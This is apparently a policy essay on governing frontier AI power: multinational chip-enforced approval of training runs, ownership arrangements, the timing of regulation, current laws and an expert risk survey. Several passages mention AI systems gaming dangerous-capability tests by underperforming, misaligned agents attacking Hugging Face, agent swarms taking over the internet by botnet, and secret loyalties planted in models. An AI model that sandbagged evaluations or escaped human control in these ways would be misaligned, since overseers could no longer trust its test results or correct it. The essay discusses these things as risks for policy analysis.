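Suppose the five democracies agree that any very large training run needs approval from four of them. The operator submits a plan, and each government that approves it signs it with a digital key. The guarantee processors count the signatures and block the job if there are fewer than four. The permission could expire after a month, so that the run would stop unless four governments renewed it. If the host country seized the building, the machines would still need signatures from other countries to run the job.

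FlexHEG could also let a country share a model without letting the recipient copy it or remove its safeguards. The weights would run only inside approved chips, on which the recipient could use the model in private. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could give a rival permanent access in this way to make its lead less threatening. A supreme court or a small country could use the same method to get a frontier model that no minister or supplier could cut off.

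Such chips would have to withstand attacks by the intelligence services of large states, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may fall short on security and handle only simple rules. They also say the method could govern only frontier models, not smaller ones on ordinary hardware. A sealed case also cannot show whether a model is safe. A rule might stop training when a model scored too well on a test of a dangerous task, but somebody could train the model to do badly on the test, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably.

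The system could itself become a means of domination. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need a software update about every three months to keep working, so whoever controlled the updates could shut down another country's data centres by withholding them. They propose publishing the design, letting every party inspect the supply chain and considering a list of uses that no later rule could forbid. Use by hospitals and newspapers would be an obvious candidate.

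### How each arrangement could fail

Some of these arrangements are easier to reverse than others. A legislature can later regulate private developers more strictly, or take them over if one pulls far ahead. Officials who run a nationalised project might not want to give it back, and nobody can recall published weights. This favours private ownership with strong inspection while several developers remain close together. It also favours publishing only models that add little to what attackers already have. The case for private ownership weakens if one company's lead starts to grow, because a regulator might then have only months to act.

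The entries below are rough judgements. They assume ordinary versions of each arrangement, without the extra safeguards.

| Arrangement | Company domination | State abuse | Misuse by individuals | Loss of human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers under regulation | The main danger, especially if one developer pulls ahead | Lower, because companies can refuse and sue | Moderate, because developers can filter requests and block users | Serious, because competition rewards haste, though inspectors can slow it |
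| Partial public ownership | Lower if the state has votes or a veto, unchanged if it only gets dividends | Higher, because the state can apply pressure as a shareholder | About the same as under private ownership | Lower only if the state uses its votes for safety and not for profit |
| Full nationalisation | Low, unless contractors run the project in practice | The main danger, because the same officials command the police | Low while the weights stay secret | Less haste at home, but secrecy can hide mistakes and foreign competition continues |
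| Joint control by several democracies | Low once the partners are in charge, but high during the years it takes to agree | Lower than with one government, if the partners can really stop each other | Low while the weights stay secret, though more sites can leak them | Partners could slow down together, but deadlock could delay an emergency stop |
| Open-weight release | Lower for published models, but developers keep the lead in new ones | Less censorship by a central supplier, but police can remove a model's refusals | The main danger, because nobody can block a user | Outsiders can find faults, but nobody can correct or recall all the copies |

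## How urgent is regulation?

A legislature can make rules for AI without first deciding who should own it, but it has to know which danger it wants to prevent. A rule that keeps hacking tools away from criminals does nothing about a chief executive with too much power, and may add to that power. The legislature also has to choose when to act, because it may not know what to require if it acts too early, and the people it wants to restrain may be strong enough to stop it if it waits too long.

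Acting too late would do the most harm if it allowed lock-in, a distribution of power that people can no longer reverse by ordinary political means such as elections, lawsuits and new laws. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a similar distinction between recoverable disasters and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back. They point out that handing decisions to AI does not cause permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace the system or change the arrangement.

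### Different dangers need different rules

If the main danger is that harmful abilities spread to too many people, the obvious remedy is to limit access. A law could make developers test whether a model helps with biological weapons, keep its weights private if it does, and check who is using its hacking abilities. Such a law has to be in force before the developer publishes the weights.

Limits on access do little to restrain a developer that is becoming too powerful. Outsiders would need to know what the company is building, including models it uses only in-house, and whose instructions those models follow. Transparency rules could require the company to disclose this. Competition authorities could also stop a developer from buying its rivals, or a cloud company from favouring the developers it has invested in.

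But competition law is slow. The US government sued Microsoft in May 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. A judge ordered the company to be broken up in 2000, an appeals court overturned the order in 2001, and a judge approved a settlement that ended the case in November 2002. If a developer's models doubled in capability every four months, they would double thirteen times in those four and a half years.

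If the state is the danger, the rules have to bind officials. A legislature could require a warrant before the police use AI to search records the government has bought, or forbid autonomous weapons from firing at the country's own citizens. Legislators can write these rules without knowing much about how the models work, and a warrant requirement would still make sense as the models change.

### Where the rules conflict

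A rule against dispersal limits access to AI, which gives more power to the company or state that decides who gets access. Suppose a law requires developers to check everyone who uses their best cyber tools. Each developer then has a list of security researchers and what they are working on, and the police may ask to see it. If a ministry approves the users instead, it can favour its friends.

Competition law can also conflict with safety when developers agree to slow down together, because a court may see competitors agreeing to restrict supply, which is usually illegal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. But if a government exempted safety agreements from competition law, companies could use their safety meetings to keep out newcomers. Breaking up a developer also has a drawback,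 because it would create two companies racing each other and two sets of weights to guard.

Limits on government use of AI can also weaken the government's control over developers. A regulator barred from using frontier AI will struggle to check a company that uses it. But if the law exempts regulators, the army and the security services, it doesn't restrict the officials who could do the most damage.

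Transparency rules conflict least with the others, though they carry some risk. Publishing the details of a dangerous test could help an attacker, and officials learn from a confidential report which company has something worth taking.

### What the current rules restrain

Most rules and promises so far concern product safety, meaning whether a model might injure, deceive or discriminate against people. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether each measure also restrains concentrated power.

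| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it restrain concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models since August 2026; many other duties start later | Partly, because it limits some government uses of AI |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Slightly, because it covers models that developers use in-house |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Slightly, through disclosure |
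| Illinois's law on AI in employment | In force since January 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way | Not yet |
| Amodei's proposals | Not law, though Anthropic has adopted some of them | Partly, if they stop one developer from pulling far ahead |

The European Union has the strongest law. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers let a public authority outside the United States put real pressure on American companies, but the law does not limit how large a developer can grow if it follows the rules.

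The Act does more to restrain governments. It bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, though it has exceptions and does not cover military or national security uses. Its stricter duties for "high-risk" systems apply to AI used in policing, border control and courts, among other areas. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

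California's law makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They must also tell the state what they have found about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which is useful if a company keeps its best model to itself. But the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes, and the law gives the state no power to block a model.

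New York's law is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up an office to oversee developers. The Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and requires them to tell workers when AI helps make decisions such as hiring. This gives workers some protection against their employers, regardless of the size of the company that trained the model.

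The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as controls inside the company, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and whether models behave as intended. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor. Basu (2026) summarises the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

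Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "super intelligence" accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. This could make a voluntary promise binding, but it could also require smaller developers to follow rules written by their largest competitors and the main supplier of their chips.

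The Federal Trade Commission enforces both consumer protection and competition law, so its inquiry into AI developers could involve either. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios described the subject as AI safety. If investigators ask only whether companies misled customers about their safeguards, the inquiry will be about products. It would be more relevant to power if they also examined the investments that tie developers to cloud companies, which commission staff described in a January 2025 report.

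### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors. He also fears what more capable agents might do if they were as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face. He writes that within six to twelve months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

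An Anthropic co-founder's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each developer with employee-like access, as some supervisors do at banks. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

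Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and slow frontier AI development as a whole. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

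The speed limits bear most directly on power. By restricting AI's share of the research for the next model, they could stop a developer from making a short lead permanent. Evaluators who see how a company trains its models might also notice an executive planting a secret loyalty in one.

But a limit can also protect the leader. If the law slowed everyone equally, the leader would keep its advantage, while a fixed limit that only the leader had reached would let the others catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He agrees that commercial competition is pushing the industry towards the worst outcomes, but disagrees that the industry should regulate itself.

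Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but the two most important governments, those of the US and China, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies". Without the support of those governments, companies can slow down only as far as competition law and their trust in one another allow.

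### The case for acting early

Laws take so long that a legislature has to start well before it needs them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and did not gain its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, over eighteen months before it takes effect. If legislators wait until they can see that a developer is getting far ahead, their rules may not take effect until several model generations later.

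In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, the length of one presidential term, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Sienicki and Sienicki express this worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's ability to control them:

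gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

The gap between AI capability and human control widens whenever capability grows faster than control. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may still have some margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Fast progress is therefore a reason to check how much margin is left.

Lobbying already costs developers very little, and their political power may grow. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, more pension funds will own them, so strict rules could reduce the savings of the voters those rules protect. Politicians whose districts depend on taxes from data centres will also have a reason to oppose such rules.

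In an interview The Economist published on 3 December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said history will be "stunned" by the power that Amodei, Altman and Musk hold, according to Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’*. He thinks individual companies can no longer moderate AI by themselves. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have too* reports that he also wants the government to reassert its authority over them and described a culture of impunity among technology executives.

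Gates has also written to the members of the next Congress. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates proposes seven steps for its first hundred days, which begin in January 2027. Vesti.bg's *„Много работни места ще изчезнат*, a Bulgarian report on the letter, lists them. Congress would:

- use AI in its own work
- pay for trials of AI in public services
- create a central federal body for AI policy
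- prepare for job losses
- require safety tests and incident reports for powerful models
- protect children who use AI companions
- invest in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats

He says that AI has destroyed relatively few jobs so far, but that Congress will be too late if it waits until the effect is much larger.

These steps would do less to limit the three executives' power than the interview might suggest. A central body could strengthen the government's position against developers, and Gates wants to reserve some kinds of work for people. But none of the seven steps deals directly with competition between developers, founders' votes or state surveillance. Gates was running Microsoft when the government sued it under competition law, so he should know how much that law can matter.

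### The case for waiting

Amodei himself gives one of the better arguments against acting too early. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The EU ran into a similar problem with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them after such models became important.

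Early rules can also protect the companies that already lead. Suppose audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. California reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. This kind of exemption may miss a small company with a dangerous model, but it does not prevent anyone from competing.

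Any new power to regulate developers would belong to whoever holds office. The Commerce Department's order against Mythos and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show how far officials may go even without a licensing law. If Congress gave the same administration the power to license every frontier model, officials could use that power against a developer whose chatbot embarrassed them. People who want strict regulation because they distrust the companies should also consider whether they trust the officials who would enforce it.

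Trump says the government does not need new laws. Hindustan Times' *Bill Gates' big AI warning* quotes his claim that the government can find harmful uses "very easily" with the existing criminal and civil justice system. This may be enough for fraud, because a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it is not enough for a pandemic. A court also cannot compensate anyone for lock-in if the new rulers ignore its decisions. In the same article, Gates says mandatory safeguards would mean "a little bit of overhead" for the industry. That may be true of safety tests, but Amodei's slowdown would cost much more.

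Legislators also learn little by waiting unless somebody collects the facts. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that transparency laws are the right place to start. Incident reports from California and New York could show Congress which failures are common and which tests predict them. People who want to wait for better knowledge therefore have a good reason to support reporting rules now.

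### What a year's delay might cost

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose lock-in would cost society 100 units, and waiting a year would save 1.5 units because better-informed rules do less damage. Let h be the chance that the opportunity to act closes during that year, for example because a developer or a ruler becomes too strong. Let g be the chance that early rules themselves cause lock-in, perhaps by giving a government the means to stay in office. Then:

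expected cost of waiting = 100h − 1.5

expected cost of acting now = 100g

Acting now is better when 100h − 1.5 is greater than 100g, which means:

h − g > 0.015

So the chance of losing the opportunity has to exceed the chance that early rules backfire by more than 1.5 percentage points.

| h | g | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3.5 | 1 | Act now |
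| 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 2 | Wait |
| 6% | 5% | 4.5 | 5 | Wait |
| 1% | 0.1% | −0.5 | 0.1 | Wait |

The calculation assumes that lock-in follows if the opportunity closes, and that rules made a year later cannot cause lock-in. If later rules could also cause it, g would be only the extra risk from acting early.

Considering lock-in a terrible prospect is not always a reason to act at once, because early rules could also cause lock-in, and the loss would be just as great. If the loss from lock-in were 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15. The worse lock-in is, the more the decision depends simply on whether h is larger than g.

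People who want to act now and people who want to wait disagree mainly about h. Amodei thinks AI could become dangerous on a huge scale within a year, while Trump dismisses the alarm as a "conspiracy". People who distrust the state contest g instead. They may agree that AI is advancing quickly but think a new licensing authority is more likely than any company to cause lock-in.

### What 272 experts expect

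One possible source for h is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks. Participants judged the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

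For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective measures.

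| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if practices continue | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth by severity, but the differences among the top four were tiny. Saeri and colleagues also asked all participants to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, and 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. This makes it less likely that the high severity score came only from specialists exaggerating the danger they study.

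The experts expected practical measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about seven percentage points, and from competitive dynamics by about ten. One participant explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, an advantage that technical measures alone can hardly reverse. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they described them so vaguely that participants may have imagined different ones.

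The participants were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a high rating could reflect concern about inequality as much as fear of a company that defies the state.

For the same reason, the 18 per cent figure cannot directly replace h. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to about 3.9 per cent a year, well above the illustration's threshold. But a loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if democracy survived it easily. Assuming early rules carried no risk of their own, acting now would be better only if more than about two-fifths of these catastrophes ended the opportunity to act, and the experts did not estimate that share.

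### Some rules can wait longer than others

The result of the calculation also depends on the rule. Legislators would learn little about warrants by waiting a year, and a warrant requirement is unlikely to help anyone seize power. If waiting saved 0.2 units and g were 0.1 per cent, acting now would be better if h exceeded 0.3 per cent. Licensing every frontier model is more complicated and easier to abuse. If waiting saved 3 units and g were 2 per cent, h would have to exceed 5 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but the threshold is plausibly lower for warrants than for licensing.

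For open-weight models, the opportunity to act may end on the day somebody publishes the first model with a new dangerous ability. A legislature therefore needs at least a testing rule before then, even if it has not decided what to do about less capable models. Competition law is also urgent, because a case begun today may take years.

Congress could also make early rules less risky by having them expire after two or three years unless it renewed them. A licensing authority that turned out to serve the president or the largest developers would then end without anyone having to abolish it. But expiry dates would also make it easier for companies to escape good rules, because their lobbyists would only have to block the renewal.
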